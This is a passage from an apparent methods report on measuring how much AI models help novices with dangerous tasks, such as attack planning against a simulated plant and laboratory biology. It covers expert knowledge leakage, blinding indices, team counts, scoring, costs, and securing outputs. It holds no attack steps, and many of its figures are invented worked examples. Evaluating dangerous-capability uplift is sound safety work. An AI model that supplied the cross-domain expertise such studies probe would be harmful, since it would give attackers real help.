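In two market experiments, trading reduced the bias by about half. Groups of nine students who knew the actual earnings traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. Less biased traders were slightly more active, and they seem to have had a rough idea that they were less biased. This suggests that some engineers will be better than others at setting their knowledge aside, and may be able to say so. Organisers could test for this beforehand by asking engineers to predict how a group of network specialists answered some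 process questions, then choosing the engineers whose predictions came closest.

More expertise may make people worse at predicting how novices will perform. In *The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999), experts, people with intermediate skill and novices predicted how long novices would take to do a complex task. A second study varied the level of expertise experimentally. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions, and techniques meant to stop them underestimating the time didn't help much.

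According to a blog post by OpenSesame, an online training company, the task was learning to use voicemail on a mobile phone. One of the techniques was to ask experts to remember how they had learned, and another was to give them a list of problems that beginners often have. The post also says that experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, but misjudged how hard each step would be. A similar problem is likely on the plant, where engineers could list everything the network specialists need to do and still underestimate how long it will take them.

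Hinds suggests that people with intermediate skill may predict novices' performance best. Organisers could therefore staff the firewalled teams with recently qualified engineers instead of senior ones. The full team would need engineers at the same level, or the teams would differ in experience as well as knowledge. Using less experienced engineers would lower the full team's score and narrow the gap that AI could close.

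There is also some evidence that learning itself makes people worse at judging what novices know. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, people studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated how many novices would know each answer. Their estimates became less accurate as they learned, which the paper attributes to a lack of good cues about what other people know. Someone who finds a question difficult can reasonably guess that others will too, but loses that clue after learning the answer.

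None of these experiments involved trained engineers using AI, and most asked for a judgement instead of a long series of actions. Together, they suggest that an engineer will usually overestimate what network specialists know, but may underestimate it when trying hard to look ignorant.

### How leakage changes the result

The effect on an exercise depends on how much leakage there is in each arm. If leakage adds a points to S0, the true score without AI, and b points to S1, the true score with AI, the measured uplift is:

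(S1 + b) − (S0 + a) = (S1 − S0) + (b − a)

Leakage therefore changes uplift by b − a. It changes the interaction by the same amount, because the full team is supposed to use its knowledge and its scores stay as they are. The gap without AI shrinks by a, so the measured gap closure is:

(S1 − S0 + b − a) / (F0 − S0 − a)

Suppose a newer model raises a true stripped team's score with AI from 55 to 60. The team still scores 30 without AI, and the full team still scores 80.

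| Leakage | Score without AI | Score with AI | Uplift | Gap | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| a = 15, b = 5 | 45 | 65 | 20 | 35 | 57% |
| a = 5, b = 15 | 35 | 75 | 40 | 45 | 89% |
| a = 10, b = 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| a = −10, b = 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 67% |

When a is 15 and b is 5, the engineers mostly leak things the AI would have told the team anyway, so their leaks help the team much more without AI than with it. The exercise misses a third of the uplift, but gap closure hardly changes because the measured uplift and the measured gap shrink by similar proportions.

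This is partly luck, but there is a reason for it. Let g be the true gap closure. Setting the measured gap closure equal to g and solving for b gives:

b = (1 − g) × a

In the example, that is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points, which is close to the 5 in the table. The condition holds whenever leaked knowledge fills the same share of each team's remaining gap. If it fills 30%, the team without AI gains 15 points because it is 50 points behind the full team, and the team with AI gains 6 because it is 20 points behind. Uplift falls from 30 points to 21, but gap closure is still 21/35, or 60%.

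Leakage does make gap closure less precise, however. If each arm's average has a standard error of 5 points, then by the approximation given earlier, the standard error of gap closure is about 12 percentage points without leakage and about 18 with a at 15 and b at 5.

The opposite pattern, with a at 5 and b at 15, is likely when engineers help mainly by spotting the AI's mistakes, since a team without AI has no such mistakes to spot. The measured uplift then rises from 30 to 40 and gap closure from 60% to 89%, which makes the AI look almost as good as a process engineer.

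Equal leakage in both arms cancels out of the uplift estimate, but it raises measured gap closure from 60% to 75% because it shrinks the gap.

Overacting ignorance lowers a team's score. In the last row of the table, the engineers without AI avoid good ideas that network specialists would have had, which lowers their score by 10 points. The engineers with AI don't need to act as much, because they are free to use whatever it suggests, so uplift appears to be 40 points instead of 30. If the engineers overact equally in both arms, uplift is correct but gap closure falls to 50%. If they overact only with AI, perhaps by following absurd advice that any network specialist would have questioned, uplift falls to 20 points and gap closure to 40%.

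No public study appears to have measured a or b in an uplift exercise. As models make fewer mistakes, engineers will have fewer to catch, so b should shrink, but a doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a future model brings a true stripped team up to 80, level with the full team, and leaves the engineers nothing to add. If a is still 15, the organisers would measure an uplift of 35 points instead of 50. A firewall that overstates the uplift from today's models could therefore understate it for more capable ones.

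## Detecting and correcting for leaked knowledge

Organisers can check for leakage before, during and after a firewall exercise. Most checks can show only that engineers probably used knowledge they were supposed to set aside. To estimate how many points that knowledge added, organisers have to compare the engineers with people who never had it.

### Recording what people know beforehand

Before anyone sees the information pack, every participant takes a test on process engineering. The engineers will do well, and their answers record what each of them already knew, which the organisers can later compare with the team's log.

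*RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026), a study of people shopping with a chatbot, used a suitable format. Participants read 30 statements about a type of product, such as digital cameras, and marked each one as definitely true, probably true, probably false, definitely false or "I don't know". These answers separate firm knowledge from hunches, so an engineer who was certain of a fact before the exercise couldn't credibly log it as a lucky guess later.

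As in screening, self-ratings can't replace a test. In the same study, self-ratings matched test scores only weakly, and self-described novices found the right product more often than self-described experts (44% against 36%). But in *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome*, Kiseleva and Montes García (2015) found that self-ratings matched tests of technical expertise well, so engineers may judge themselves better than shoppers do.

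If the test covered only the facts that matter on the simulated plant, it could itself cause leakage, because the whole team would learn from it what to think about. The organisers could instead use 60 statements, of which perhaps ten are relevant, without telling anyone which ten.

### Decisions without a source

Each day of the exercise, while people still remember what they did, a staff member should open the sources named in each team's log and flag any correct decision that has no source or whose source doesn't support it.

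A flag does not prove that knowledge leaked, because people sometimes guess correctly. Suppose a team without AI logs 12 decisions as guesses between three options, and 9 turn out to be right. Blind guessing would produce 9 or more correct answers only about 0.4% of the time. But network specialists may guess better than that, since labels and common sense rule out some options. If they are right half the time, the probability rises to about 7%, so the result is much weaker evidence of a leak. The organisers therefore need to know how often genuine non-specialists guess correctly on the same task.

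They should also look for too few correct guesses. If non-specialists guess correctly half the time and a firewalled team gets only one of its 12 guesses right, its engineers are probably acting more ignorant than a real outsider would be.

For teams with AI, the most useful log entries are about advice the team rejected. If a team rejects seven of the AI's ten wrong suggestions but only one of its ten sound ones, and gives no permitted reason, somebody on the team can probably tell sound advice from wrong advice.

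Scoring the task at several points makes these entries easier to interpret. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends measuring success at key points along a procedure, and those measurements can also help to locate a leak. If a team was stuck on a step for three hours, then finished it minutes after an unsourced suggestion, it probably had help from its engineer.

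### Asking people what they held back

At the end of each day, every engineer reviews the log alone and marks where they knew a better move, kept quiet about something or may have let something slip. If the team arrived at a withheld idea soon afterwards with no source, the idea probably leaked. The network specialists answer separately and may remember hints the engineer gave unknowingly. They can also say whether they would have tried an idea that the engineer avoided, which helps to identify overacting.

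The organisers should ask about conversations outside the team too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task. Engineers on the firewalled and full teams could easily be colleagues.

People will admit to more leaks if they don't lose pay for it. In the exit survey for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Organisers can likewise calculate results with and without the teams that reported leaks, but this corrects only for leaks that people noticed and were willing to mention.

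People can also be wrong about where their beliefs came from. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that compares a heart procedure with a sham version. Patients said which one they thought they had received, and whether their answer rested on definite information or was just an assumption. Some counted guesses, or improbable readings of some signal, as definite information.

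### Blind judging

In blind judging, readers see anonymised logs and guess whether each came from a firewalled team or from genuine non-specialists. If they can tell the two apart, the firewalled engineers are behaving differently from people without their training.

The organisers have to remove anything that could identify a team. Hong and colleagues gave participants code numbers and invented names such as "Wise Wolf", and they mixed samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. Readers of exercise logs should not see the scores, since a high score suggests an expert.

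The closest precedent is *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021). Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Another 221 people then judged whether each description was genuine, and were correct about 59% of the time.

Judges from the group being imitated did best. When sighted people pretended to be blind, blind judges had a sensitivity of 0.94 (zero means a judge can't tell the difference), compared with 0.44 for sighted judges who rarely met blind people. A judge who favoured neither answer would be right about 68% of the time at the first value and 59% at the second. Sighted judges were better at spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted (0.67, against 0.24 for blind judges). Network specialists are therefore the natural choice to read exercise logs.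 A few process engineers could also read them, in case they recognise a professional habit that outsiders would miss.

Clinical trials have a standard way to summarise such guesses, because patients and doctors often aren't supposed to know who received the real treatment. The Bang blinding index, as Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, define it, is calculated separately for each group:

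Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly and 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance. In one trial, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a human sonographer had made an initial interpretation. When the AI had made it, they were right 557 times, wrong 427 times and unsure 756 times, which gives an index of 0.07. A common rule of thumb is to accept values between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3 for a looser standard. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these limits ad hoc and warn against relying on them too heavily.

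Suppose readers of the plant logs judge 20 from each kind of team.

| Who wrote the log | Readers say "engineer" | Readers say "no engineer" | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalled teams | 9 | 8 | 3 | (9 − 8) / 20 = 0.05 |
| Genuine non-specialists | 3 | 14 | 3 | (14 − 3) / 20 = 0.55 |

Readers suspected an engineer three times as often in the firewalled logs as in the others, but they were reluctant to make the accusation. The judges in the street-crossing study were similarly reluctant and tended to call descriptions genuine. An organiser who calculated the index only for the firewalled teams would therefore wrongly think the engineers had passed as outsiders.

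Petroff and colleagues criticise the Bang index because it assumes that people with no information choose both answers equally often, which they may not. Their alternative is the difference between the two groups of logs in how often readers say "engineer". With the "don't know" answers split evenly, this is 10.5/20 − 4.5/20, or 0.30. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to almost 0.6, so 20 logs per group are too few to show whether readers can tell the groups apart. Petroff and colleagues prefer not to offer "don't know" at all, because its use depends so much on how staff ask the question. In the heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another.

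### What a classifier can find

Knowledge may have leaked even if readers can't tell the logs apart. After playing their own games of Battleship or Hangman, participants in experiments by Mazor and colleagues watched replays of other people's games and tried to spot players who were pretending not to know the answer. They were right 51% of the time in both games, no better than chance. People who were good at pretending were no better than others at detecting it.

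A reader's confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right either. In *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators tried to tell a real person from an impersonator and succeeded in 17 of 30 games, which is also consistent with chance. Those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average.

A simple statistical classifier did better than the people watching the replays. It was 72% accurate in Battleship and 60% accurate in Hangman, using only three features of each person's play: the typical time per guess, how sensible the guesses were given what a real player would know, and the number of irrational guesses. The Battleship figure comes from choosing between two games, which is easier than judging one. By a standard conversion, 72% corresponds to about 66% for single games.

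An exercise log contains similar information, provided that the software records the time of each entry.

| Feature of the log | What might reveal an engineer |
|---|---|
| Time between a new reading and the next decision | Unusually quick decisions when the reading is important |
| Quality of decisions, given the permitted information | Better choices than the information supports |
| Unreasonable decisions | More of them than outsiders make, which suggests overacting |
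| Checks that find nothing | Fewer of them, because the engineer knows they are unnecessary |
| Differences between one attempt and the next | Attempts that are too alike in length or in the order of steps |
| Wording of entries | Precise names for components where outsiders describe what they want to happen |

The evidence on whether wording reveals expertise is mixed. In Kostric and colleagues' study, shoppers in the top fifth of test scores mentioned an average of 9.0 specific product features per conversation, against 6.8 for those in the bottom fifth. But when AI models used transcripts to sort shoppers into novices, intermediates and experts, the best model was right only 52% of the time. The study's definition put roughly 60% of people in the intermediate group, so always answering "intermediate" would probably have been at least as accurate. Newer models may do better.

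How people type may also reveal their expertise. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, recorded 40 students as they typed 1,270 questions to a chatbot, and found that experts typed technical terms faster and more steadily. A language model that used both text and typing estimated students' self-rated expertise with an average error of 0.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 from text alone. It needed labelled examples from the same student to do this well, so organisers would have to collect such examples from each engineer beforehand.

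Search records may also show signs of leaked knowledge. Kiseleva and Montes García found that experts were less swayed by the order of search results, and *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018) cites earlier work in which experts visited a wider variety of websites. But if only the network specialists type searches and prompts, as a strict firewall requires, most of this evidence will be about them. The main place to look for leaked knowledge among the engineers is then their own log entries.

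A classifier also needs enough examples to train on. Mazor and colleagues had about 1,000 players, while an exercise may produce a few dozen logs, which a classifier with enough features can separate perfectly by chance. The organisers should choose three or four features in advance and test the classifier only on teams it wasn't trained on.

A classifier that labels 60% of logs correctly makes far too many errors to justify disqualifying individual teams. It can show that firewalled teams as a group behave differently from outsiders, but not how much that difference changed their scores, or even whether the engineers helped their teams or held them back.

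### Correcting the result with genuine non-specialists

The strongest check is to run a few extra teams in which a genuine non-specialist takes the engineer's place, some with AI and some without. These check teams do the same task under the same firewall rules. Their scores provide estimates of a and b, the points that leakage adds without and with AI:

a ≈ firewalled score without AI − check score without AI

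b ≈ firewalled score with AI − check score with AI

Suppose the engineers mostly help by catching the AI's mistakes, as in one of the earlier examples.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalled teams | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| Check teams | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Difference | a = 5 | b = 15 | b − a = 10 |

The corrected uplift is 40 − 10, or 30 points. The full team scores 80 without AI, so the corrected gap is 50 points and gap closure falls from 89% to 60%.

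There is a catch, which becomes clear when the correction is written out. Let M0 and M1 be the firewalled teams' scores without and with AI, and C0 and C1 the check teams' scores:

(M1 − M0) − [(M1 − C1) − (M0 − C0)] = C1 − C0

The firewalled scores cancel out, so the corrected uplift equals the check teams' uplift. Its precision therefore depends only on the check group, no matter how many firewalled teams there are.

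Suppose each arm has 12 firewalled teams and 3 check teams, and individual team scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points. The standard error of an arm's average is then 5 points for the firewalled teams and 10 for the check teams.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift before correction | 40 | 26 to 54 |
| Net leakage (b − a) | 10 | −21 to 41 |
| Uplift after correction | 30 | 2 to 58 |

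The correction doubles the width of the interval, and the standard error of gap closure rises from about 15 to 22 percentage points. The organisers can't be confident that there was any net leakage. Finding no significant difference between firewalled and check teams would therefore be weak evidence that the firewall worked.

Organisers who repeat the same kind of exercise could get a better estimate by combining the two results. Suppose earlier rounds had shown that net leakage averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points between exercises. Organisers could add this uncertainty to the firewalled result, then average the two uplifts, giving more weight to the more precise one. The combined estimate would be 36 points, with an interval of about 18 to 54. But no public study provides such a figure for leakage, and organisers who guessed too low a standard deviation would put too much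 weight on the firewalled result, which is biased by leakage.

The check teams must also be similar to the firewalled teams in everything except process knowledge. If the engineers are better at solving problems, the calculation counts that advantage as leakage. Suppose their greater general ability adds 6 points with or without AI, so that the less able check teams score 24 and 54 instead of 30 and 60. The corrected uplift is still 30, but gap closure falls from 60% to 54%. If their ability adds 2 points without AI and 8 with it, the check teams score 28 and 52, and the corrected uplift is only 24. The replacements therefore need to be matched on reasoning and AI skill, just as members of any stripped team do.

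The correction also leaves in any effect of the firewall itself. Check teams also have to wait for answers from the exercise staff, so if waiting hurts teams without AI more than teams with it, the corrected uplift will still be too high.

### When to rerun the exercise

No established limit exists for acceptable leakage, so the organisers should set one before they see any scores. A sensible rule is to rerun the exercise with stripped teams if the correction would change the safety decision. For example, if an organisation has decided to add safeguards at an uplift of 35 points, correcting a firewalled result from 40 to 30 would change the decision. An interval of 2 to 58 includes the 35-point threshold, so it can't settle whether the safeguards are needed.

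A rerun is also necessary if leakage has filled most of the gap between the check teams' score and the full team's. If check teams score 30, the full team scores 80, and firewalled teams without AI score 70, the engineers have supplied 40 of the 50 points that the AI was supposed to supply. Half of the gap seems a reasonable limit, which in the plant exercise means 25 points of leakage in the arm without AI.

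The check teams are already stripped teams, so the organisers can keep their scores and add more such teams, as long as the task, the AI model and the rules stay the same. They should also publish the firewalled result, since the difference between it and the stripped-team result would be one of the first public measurements of how much knowledge trained experts leak.

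## Number of teams, scoring and cost

With only three check teams in each arm, the corrected uplift on the plant could have been anywhere from 2 to 58 points. Small exercises often produce a range this wide, so organisers should work out how many teams they need before recruiting.

### Counting teams instead of people

Each team makes one attempt on the simulated plant and gets one score, so adding a fourth member may change the score but does not give the organisers another observation.

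Scoring each member separately adds little, because teammates share ideas and mistakes. If a team has m members, and any two members' scores have a correlation of r, the team provides as much information as this number of independent people:

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the scores of a team's three members have a correlation of 0.8, the team provides about as much information as 1.15 independent people. If an analyst treated 13 such teams as 39 independent people, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times the reported one.

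Organisers also have to assign AI to whole teams, since a member who had it would share the answers with those who didn't.

### A calculation from RAND's scores

The attack-planning study by Mouton and colleagues at RAND is one of the few sources on how much such teams differ. Scores for its 12 main teams, on a scale from 1 to 9, had a variance of about 0.79 within arms, or a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The number of teams needed in each arm is roughly:

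n ≈ 15.7 × variance / difference²

The difference is the smallest one the organisers want to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². By convention, the 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when AI has no effect, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Detecting an uplift of one point therefore takes 15.7 × 0.79, or about 13, teams per arm. Detecting half a point takes about 50 per arm, because halving the difference quadruples the number of teams needed. The interaction involves four arms instead of two, which doubles the factor of 15.7 to 31.4, so detecting a one-point interaction takes about 25 teams per arm.

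RAND let each member work for up to 80 hours, which is 240 person-hours for a team of three.

| Difference to detect | Teams per arm | Arms | Teams in total | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 1 point | 13 | 2 | 26 | 6,240 |
| Uplift of half a point | 50 | 2 | 100 | 24,000 |
| Interaction of 1 point | 25 | 4 | 100 | 24,000 |
| Interaction of half a point | 100 | 4 | 400 | 96,000 |

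Detecting a one-point interaction takes about four times as many teams as detecting a one-point uplift, which matches the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The formula slightly underestimates the number of teams needed when samples are small, so adding one team per arm is sensible.

Few studies are large enough for this. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. That would make 36 teams of three, or nine teams in each of four arms, which could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 1.7 points or larger.

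Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. But a real change of that size would have reached statistical significance at most about half the time, and 80% power would have required a change of about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for their result is roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points, so AI could still have helped by half a point.

The variance of 0.79 is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 teams. The true figure could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.4, so detecting a one-point difference might take from 7 to 39 teams per arm. Organisers can recalculate the variance halfway through, without looking at which arm is ahead, and add teams if necessary.

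### Missed uplift and false alarms

An exercise with 80% power will miss one real effect in five. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend 95% power. Detecting a one-point uplift then takes 21 teams per arm instead of 13. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05, arguing that false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. Detecting the same uplift at that threshold takes 22 teams per arm with 80% power, or 32 with 95% power.

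For a decision about safeguards, missing real uplift is a more serious mistake than a false alarm, because it may leave attackers with real help, whereas a false alarm leads a company to add protection it didn't need. Organisers who can afford only 13 teams per arm can still have 95% power if they test only for improvement and accept an 11% chance of a false alarm.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. If AI really makes no difference, showing that its effect is less than one point in either direction takes about 14 teams per arm. Of the nine public evaluations in their review, four gave no sample size and two had ten or fewer people in each group.

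### Getting more information from each team

RAND's four scenarios differed in difficulty, with average scores from 2.69 to 4.22. Comparing teams with and without AI on the same scenario removes the noise from these differences. In RAND's data, this lowers the variance from 0.79 to about 0.57 and the number of teams needed to detect a one-point difference from 13 per arm to 9. Part of that reduction may be due to chance, since each scenario had only three main teams. An exercise in which every team attacks the same simulated plant also avoids this noise, but it tests only one scenario.

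Giving team members a reasoning test beforehand can also reduce the number of teams needed. If teams' average test results correlate at 0.5 with their exercise scores, adjusting for the test removes a quarter of the variance, so 10 teams per arm are enough instead of 13.

Scoring single steps helps most when few teams finish. Suppose AI raises the share of teams that complete the whole attack from 5% to 15%. Detecting that would take about 138 teams per arm. If judges instead score several process steps and average the results, every team provides useful information, including those that fail. Suppose there are k steps, and a team's scores on any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the average, as a share of the variance for a single step, is:

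(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With a correlation of 0.5 between step scores, an exercise that scores four steps needs 0.625 times as many teams as one that scores a single step, or about 38% fewer. Scoring ten steps would lower the ratio only to 0.55.

However, teams that fail early never reach the later steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small trial at Los Alamos in which only one of the five people without AI was still in the running on the third day of the first attempt, compared with three of the five with AI. The paper recommends dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. In the plant exercise, the standard help for teams that get stuck serves the same purpose.

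Results for single steps are easy to over-interpret. The 153-person laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure, but according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller ones. The same people produced all 17 results, so a few strong participants could have put the AI group ahead on many measures at once. The pattern could therefore be due to chance, which would be very unlikely if the measures were independent.

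### Judging the plans

RAND's eight judges, four for each field, first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained that score first, then the judge who had given the highest did the same, and the others added any new points. Everyone then submitted a final score. This is a form of the Delphi method, which aims to pool experts' knowledge and clear up misunderstandings before they give their final answers.

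The judges mostly agreed from the start, so Mouton and colleagues suggest that future judges could work separately and discuss only large disagreements. That would save time but could bias the result. Since discussion tended to lower scores, the arm with more disputed plans would lose more points. AI could easily increase disagreement if only some judges notice its fluently written mistakes. Judges should discuss every plan or none, and organisers should keep the original scores to check whether discussion changed the uplift.

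The judges must not know which teams had AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the plans and using judges who have no other role in the study. Judges may still recognize AI's writing style, so teams could submit their plans as short answers on a standard form. The paper also suggests a minimum level of agreement between judges, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

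Adding judges usually costs less than adding teams. Suppose half of the variation in a single judge's scores reflects real differences between plans, and the rest is the judge's own error. Averaging four judges' scores raises the share that reflects real differences to 80%. If RAND's variance of 0.79 came from four such judges per field, using only one per field would raise the number of teams needed from 13 per arm to 20. At two hours per plan, using four judges per field instead of one would add about 250 hours of judging but save 3,360 hours of team time.

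Software can record whether the process on the simulated plant responded as a team intended, so no judge has to assess this. Judges are still useful for deciding which field's work succeeded or failed.

### Combining the two fields' scores

RAND combines the biology and operations scores by taking their geometric mean, √(biology × operations). The plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations gets 2.37, while an ordinary average would give it 2.88. The lower figure is more realistic because an attack whose biology doesn't work will fail even if its operations are good.

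Even 2.37 may be too high, because RAND's scale starts at 1. A plan with entirely unworkable biology and flawless operations would get 3, the same as a plan that scored 3 in both fields. If the organisers subtract 1 from both scores before combining them and add 1 back to the result, the hypothetical plan with unworkable biology gets 1, and the real plan's score falls from 2.37 to 1.94.

A cross-domain exercise should not use a combined score as its main outcome, because it can hide what happened in the missing field. In RAND's exercise, the teams with one of the two models scored 0.88 points higher for operations and 0.50 lower for biology than the internet-only teams, but the combined scores differed by only 0.12. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the same pattern in a larger exercise would mean AI had helped with operations and possibly made the biology worse.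 If biology were the missing field, there would be no sign of cross-domain uplift.

Scoring the missing field separately can also reduce the number of teams needed to detect an effect. Suppose AI raises biology scores by one point and leaves operations scores unchanged. If the two scores start out about equal, the combined score rises by about half a point, and detecting that takes about 50 teams per arm. Detecting the full point in biology scores would take only 27 teams per arm, even though RAND's biology scores varied more (variance 1.71) than the combined ones.

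For the plant, the process-engineering score should therefore be the main outcome, and organisers should commit to it before the exercise starts. The combined score and the share of teams that complete the whole attack can be secondary outcomes, which show whether better process engineering made the attack more likely to work.

### What the two designs cost

Published budgets are rare. METR (2026) puts the cost of the 153-person laboratory trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and reports that four people worked on it for more than a year. Two leading biology benchmarks, which test models without human participants, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a study.

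The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* gives a much lower figure of about $10,000 for each new model. An engineer would use AI to complete 50 software tasks of about an hour each, or about $200 an hour. Scarce experts could cost ten times as much. The plan is cheap partly because it has no control group and only estimates how long the tasks would take without AI. At $200 an hour, pay for the 6,240 hours in the two-arm exercise would be about $1.25 million.

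Most of the laboratory trial's costs were fixed, and METR points out that it is simple to give recruited participants another model. But when participants can use several models, their results don't show what each one contributes. Measuring that requires a separate arm for each model, with its own teams, and every additional team takes another 240 hours.

If an organisation already has suitable experts, a knowledge firewall may be only slightly cheaper than stripped teams. Suppose process engineers cost $200 an hour and everyone else costs $100. Each design has two arms of 13 three-person teams, and a firewalled team includes one engineer. To find people without process knowledge, the organisers screen four applicants for each place, at three hours per applicant. Firewalled teams need one hour of staff time for every ten hours of work, to answer requests and check logs.

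| Cost | Stripped teams | Firewalled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Team members' pay | $624,000 | $832,000 |
| Screening | $94,000 | $84,000 |
| Staff for requests and logs | – | $77,000 |
| Three check teams per arm | – | $144,000 |
| Total | $718,000 | $1,137,000 |

On these invented figures, the firewall costs almost 60% more than using stripped teams. Even if the organisation counts its own engineers' time in the firewalled teams as free, the total falls only to $721,000, about the same as for stripped teams, because the network specialists still have to pass the screen and the check teams still cost money. A firewall is cheaper only if suitable replacements for the engineers are much harder to find than this example assumes, or if the organisers skip the check teams and accept that they can't measure leakage.

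Either design needs an arm of full teams to calculate gap closure, which would add $416,000 to the cost. Full teams may also be the hardest to recruit, since METR notes that teams of experts are harder to find than novices.

The figures exclude the cost of the simulator. Building it is a large fixed cost, but running extra copies is cheap. Firewalled teams will use it for longer, because they have to write logs and wait for answers. An exercise in a physical laboratory costs more per team, because staff must supervise novices constantly for safety. AI agents could do some of the piloting, as one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested, and might find faults in the task before the organisers pay anyone to attempt it.

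### Keeping the outputs secure

If the task is close to the real one, a plan that scores well is dangerous, and so are the chat logs and the judges' comments. RAND kept all the work on a protected network and gave teams access to the models only through its own chat interface, but it didn't require security clearances. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that some practitioners said an organisation might recruit only people with clearances, or only its own employees, but AI company staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers.

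With more teams, more people also learn how the two fields fit together. The exercise with 26 teams has 78 participants, and the one with 100 teams has 300. This is another reason to choose a proxy task that is harmless even when somebody solves it. Organisers can also show each judge only the steps in their own field, and let only a small panel see whole plans.

Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to assess. Paskov and colleagues describe a compromise in which an advisory board reviews what is safe to publish, and approved readers get more detail than the public. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes hold the study plans in a secure registry, so auditors can later check whether the organisers changed their main outcome.

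### Whether the results arrive in time

AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. RAND's exercise took seven weeks, not counting preparation or judging, so a similar exercise would also finish too late for most release decisions.

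The model can change during the exercise. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Organisers should get the developer to keep the same version available until the last team finishes.

METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and testing each new model with benchmarks in between. The trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do. This works if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

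Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a statistical model to forecast each new AI model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. There isn't enough data for that yet, because only five of the nine evaluations in their review had an uplift ratio, and those five used several different tasks.

Organisers can save time more simply by reusing scores from earlier teams without AI, since those scores don't depend on which model is being tested. With scores from 26 such teams, detecting a one-point uplift from a new model takes only nine new teams with AI, or 2,160 person-hours. But the comparison is no longer fully randomised, and any chance error in the old scores affects every later result. Organisers should also run a few teams without AI each time to check whether better search engines have made the task easier.

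Late results are still useful if they show a large uplift, because newer models will probably help at least as much unless their safeguards are stronger. A finding of no uplift goes out of date much faster, since the next model may be able to supply the missing expertise.

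## How far a result carries over to real attackers

An exercise measures how particular people do with a particular model on a harmless task, but a safety decision concerns attackers, who may differ from those people in skill, patience and access to AI. Four recent trials help show how much these differences matter. Each compared people with and without AI on work most of them had no training in, much like the two stripped arms of a cross-domain exercise. However, the tasks required knowledge of only one field, as in the BCG trial.

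| Trial | Participants | AI models | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, written biology problems | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely with AI (0.74 to 2.62) |
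| Los Alamos pilot, laboratory work | 10 novices | o1 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| RAND, cyberattacks | 157 novices and technical people | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Mostly no significant uplift |

### Written problems

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could compare answers from several models.

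The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the paper describes it as 4.16 times greater accuracy. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its starting level. From a 5% baseline, the odds ratio's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

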